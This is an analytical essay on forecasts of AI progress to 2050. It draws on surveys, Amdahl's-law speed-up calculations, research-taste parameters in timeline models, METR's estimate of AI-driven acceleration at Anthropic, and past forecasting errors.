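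In August, Anthropic surveyed US adults and its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, also think a machine could do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that an economic model based on their answers produced median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Anthropic's staff know more than most people about what is coming, but they also work for a company that benefits from high expectations.

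### How wording changes the dates

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

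The options in a survey can also affect its results. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute offered only a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030, so anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario still had to choose it.

Neither of the 2026 questions separates the matching view from the search view. A machine can fail at 10% of the tasks in a job and still meet the panel's milestone. If choosing problems makes up 5% of a mathematician's tasks, a machine with no research taste could meet it. The question about Nobel-level discoveries does not specify who chooses the problem. In 2024, two creators of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry, but people had chosen what the program should predict.

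Forecasts define human-level machine intelligence differently, but their median dates have stayed near the middle of the century for a long time, even as machines have improved enormously. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu cites a 2014 poll in which experts expected human-level ability around 2050. Perhaps the experts were right all along, or perhaps they chose a date far enough away that they would not soon be proved wrong.

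### If machines match people

If machines match human imagination and intuition, they could choose research questions and think of concepts without waiting for a person. The panel's milestone would then probably arrive before 2050, because machines would have the abilities for which people are still most often needed in non-physical work.

Discovery would speed up more in mathematics than in medicine, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. If that wait takes up half of a project, a machine that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Better intuition could help researchers avoid some trials that were going to fail, but it couldn't make patients recover sooner.

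AI research is in between, because its experiments are much faster than clinical trials but need a lot of computing power. It is also the field where progress could speed up further progress, since a better machine would be better at designing the next one.

### If people must supply the ideas

If machines remain searchers, the pace of research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Let *f* be the share of the work that machines take over, measured by the time people used to need for it, and let *k* be how many times faster the machines do it. Then

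speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If machines do 80 days of the work in a 100-day project 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster than before.

| Share done by machines (*f*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
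| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once machines are 100 times faster than people, making them even faster hardly helps, and giving them more of the work is much more useful. If Anthropic's staff are right that machines will be able to do 80% of their work by 2030, that work can speed up at most fivefold until machines take over some of the remaining 20%.

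Even so, at 4.8 times the current speed, the 24 years to 2050 would contain about 115 years' worth of research at today's pace. Someone who holds the search view can therefore expect enormous changes by 2050, with people still choosing the questions.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Each discovery needs a fixed amount of human work, and nothing can replace it.
- People and machines take turns, so nobody thinks about the next question while the machines work on the present one.
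- People don't get faster at their own part, though a machine that summarises results well might help them.
- Machines have the same speed advantage at every task they take over.

A comparison with programming shows how to test the first of these. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of a company's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. A company that produces far more than twice as much code as before must be using some of it in place of other work, or writing code that adds little.

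Cheap trials can replace human judgement in a similar way. Instead of a researcher spending a day deciding which of 20 approaches to use, a machine could try all 20. Suppose that trials replace a share *j* of the original work, and that each hour of judgement takes *m* hours' worth of trials to replace, measured at human speed. The formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f* − *j*) + (*f* + *jm*)/*k*)

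With *f* = 0.8, *k* = 100, *j* = 0.15 and *m* = 20, the speed-up is 11.4 instead of 4.8. With *m* = 100, the speed-up is 4.8 again, because a machine that is 100 times faster takes an hour to run the trials that replace an hour of judgement. Trials save time only when *m* is smaller than *k*.

### If search becomes cheap enough

As machines get faster and cheaper, they can replace more judgement with trial and error, so at some point it may hardly matter whether they have human-like intuition.

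Computers already win at chess through fast search, without the broad human ability that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought the game needed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion 18 years later, but it could only play chess.

By 2050, cheap search could make up for a machine's mediocre judgement, but not for a complete lack of judgement. In the earlier example of a solution with 50 decisions, a model that chose correctly 80% of the time needed about 49,000 attempts for an even chance of success, while a model that was right 90% of the time needed about 135. If the cost of an attempt halves every year, using the weaker model will cost as little in eight and a half years as using the stronger one does now. Pure guessing would take about 150 years to become as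 cheap as the 80% model is today.

None of this helps without a way to check the answers. For example, cheaper computing doesn't reduce the amount of judging a company's directors have to do when choosing a merger, unless machines learn to judge well.

Different fields could therefore end up in different cases. Mathematics in 2050 might need no human ideas while politics still depends on them. The panel's milestone requires machines to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where they do worst.

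### Research taste in forecasting models

Some forecasters build mathematical models of what happens when AI does AI research. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first major milestone is full coding automation, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Research taste becomes most important after that.

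*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which includes forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, gives a simple way to estimate when coding will be fully automated. Kokotajlo thinks AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He expects this gain to double every five months, and full automation to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from summer 2026, full automation would arrive in spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 4% faster today, which he considers roughly the lower limit, the same calculation would give early 2030.

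In the model, the pace of research after that depends on how many experiments a company can run and how much it learns from each one. Taste determines the second. Two numbers describe it:

- One is how much more a top researcher gets from the same experiments than a median researcher. Lifland recently raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4, and Halstead's is 4.35.
- The other is how quickly AI's taste improves as its general capabilities grow. Lifland raised this from 2.1 to 2.3, Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3.

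The first number measures how much more search is needed to make up for weaker intuition. If it is 4, a laboratory with median taste can match one with the best taste by running four times as many experiments. That multiple is small compared with those in the chess and guessing examples, so even mediocre taste could take machines a long way in AI research.

Four times as many experiments may still be hard to run. Suppose that machines automate coding in 2028 and that, with top-level taste, they would need five more years to match the best people at everything, getting there in 2033. With median taste and the same number of experiments per year, they would need 20 years and get there in 2048. This is only an illustration, and it ignores growth in computing power, but it shows how a disagreement about taste can move a forecast from the early 2030s to the late 2040s.

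The date of full coding automation depends much less on taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. The same article criticises the AI Futures Model for depending heavily on its assumption about whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that assumption alone can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's model can't show how fast progress would be after AI overtakes human researchers, because in the AI Futures Model superhuman taste drives this later acceleration.

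There is little evidence for the taste estimates. Lifland and Halstead were influenced by early results from P-Zero Research, which found that Claude Opus 5 had about as much research taste as human experts on tasks with verifiable results. It is uncertain how well this result, like other measures of research taste, carries over to questions that take years to settle. All three forecasters also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make their dates too early even if the model were right.

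### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside evidence on whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

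When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it for themselves.

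Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve because of both better methods and more computing power. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without extra computing power, better methods have to contribute three units, or three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
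2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If this is as important as their own work, progress on methods grows only with the square root of the amount of work. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the work.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra arrives at about tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

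A tenfold speed-up would mean that people were already a fairly small bottleneck. In the formula for human ideas, machines would have to do at least 90% of the original work, however fast they are, and about 91% if they are 100 times faster than people. Machines would have to have taken over some of the judgement that used to fill a researcher's day, or cheap experiments would have to have replaced it.

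That would be strong evidence against the search view in AI research, but it depends on a chain of estimates. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, step 1 gives 1.8 times the progress on methods, and step 2 gives about 3.2 times the work. Machines could supply the increase by doing 70% of the work. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where search works best.

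### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1957 | by 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| A computer beats people at Go | 1997 | a century or more | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| A computer beats a top Go professional | 2014 | about 2024 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
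| Person-sized robots do simple chores | 2008 | by 2010 | still unreliable in 2026 |
| Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2035 | proved the same month |

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the chess prediction in a 1957 talk. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In the published version they wrote that "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans." In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra, but machines began to solve famous problems only in 2026. Simon and Newell had a reasonable theory of intuition but underestimated how much a machine would have to learn. Chess masters recognise tens of thousands of patterns, and nobody in 1957 had a practical way to give a computer that many.

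Forecasts about Go, by contrast, underestimated progress. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had created one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, though he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat a professional the following year. Coulom knew more than almost anyone about the existing programs, but their slow improvement was a poor guide to how soon a network that learned its own judgement could win.

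In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of computing power to forecast that robots with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the part of the human retina that processes images. Because the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that tissue, he put its power at roughly 100 trillion instructions a second, 10,000 times that of a typical 2008 computer. Closing that gap takes about 13 doublings, which is 20 years if computing power doubles every 18 months and 27 years if it doubles every two years.

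It is too early to judge that date, but Moravec got the order of events wrong. He expected robots to progress from the abilities of a lizard through those of a mouse and a monkey before they reached human reasoning. Instead, machines proved the Riemann hypothesis while they still couldn't do laundry. A lack of computing power doesn't explain this, because a single modern AI chip performs more operations per second than Moravec estimated for the whole brain. He wrote that if some skills eluded robots even with enough computing power, it would suggest that brains have an ability computers lack. A shortage of practice with real objects is a simpler explanation, but he didn't account for it in his calculation.

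Hsu assumed the opposite, that the main obstacle was people's limited understanding of their machines. He described AI as a search through an almost infinite number of possible programs, and found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding. He thought people with edited genes might eventually provide it. Developers have since improved neural networks greatly, mostly with more data, more computing power and better training, while still understanding little of what happens inside them.

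The Riemann forecast came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. According to Mowshowitz, the predicted date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't update their predictions, so people who were paying attention probably expected a proof before 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026. Claude put the chance of a proof within a particular 40-day window at 0.05%, and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

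Part of the problem was that forecasters relied on how quickly people had solved such problems. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI and the Millennium problems, many who gave low chances pointed out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. That record reflects the pace of human mathematicians, so it was little help in predicting how quickly AI might solve the rest.

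A surprise can also push forecasts too far. After the Riemann proof, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

Famous forecasting errors are a biased sample, because people rarely retell forecasts that were about right. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, and now estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. They are assessing their own forecast, but it has clearly done better than most forecasts in the table.

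Past forecasts tended to be too early when they assumed that success at calculation would extend to everything people can do, and too late when they treated intuition as a barrier in fields where answers can be checked reliably. A forecast for 2050 could easily make both mistakes, by expecting household robots too soon and scientific theories from machines too late.

### What present trends can't show

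Forecasters disagree even about how fast AI is improving now. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Models trained to reason improved about two to three times as fast as others. But several curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

Curves that look alike over three years can diverge widely over 24. At the pace before October 2025, the period to 2050 would bring 24 years' worth of progress, and at a steady twice that pace it would bring 48. If the pace instead doubled every year, starting at twice the old pace, the first four years alone would bring 30 years' worth. The data up to 2026 can't show which of these will happen, and the acceleration might also end when companies run out of money, electricity or easy improvements.

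Well-informed people have changed their minds quickly. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier again at the start of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how AI speeds up AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

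These measures also leave out much of what the two views disagree about. Researchers can plot chess ratings, computing power, benchmark scores and the length of software tasks, which all have clear results. Nobody has comparable data over time for inventing new concepts, the ability that supporters of the search view consider most human, so there is no trend to extend to 2050. Machines have produced only a few candidate concepts, most of them in 2026, and mathematicians haven't yet decided how useful those are.
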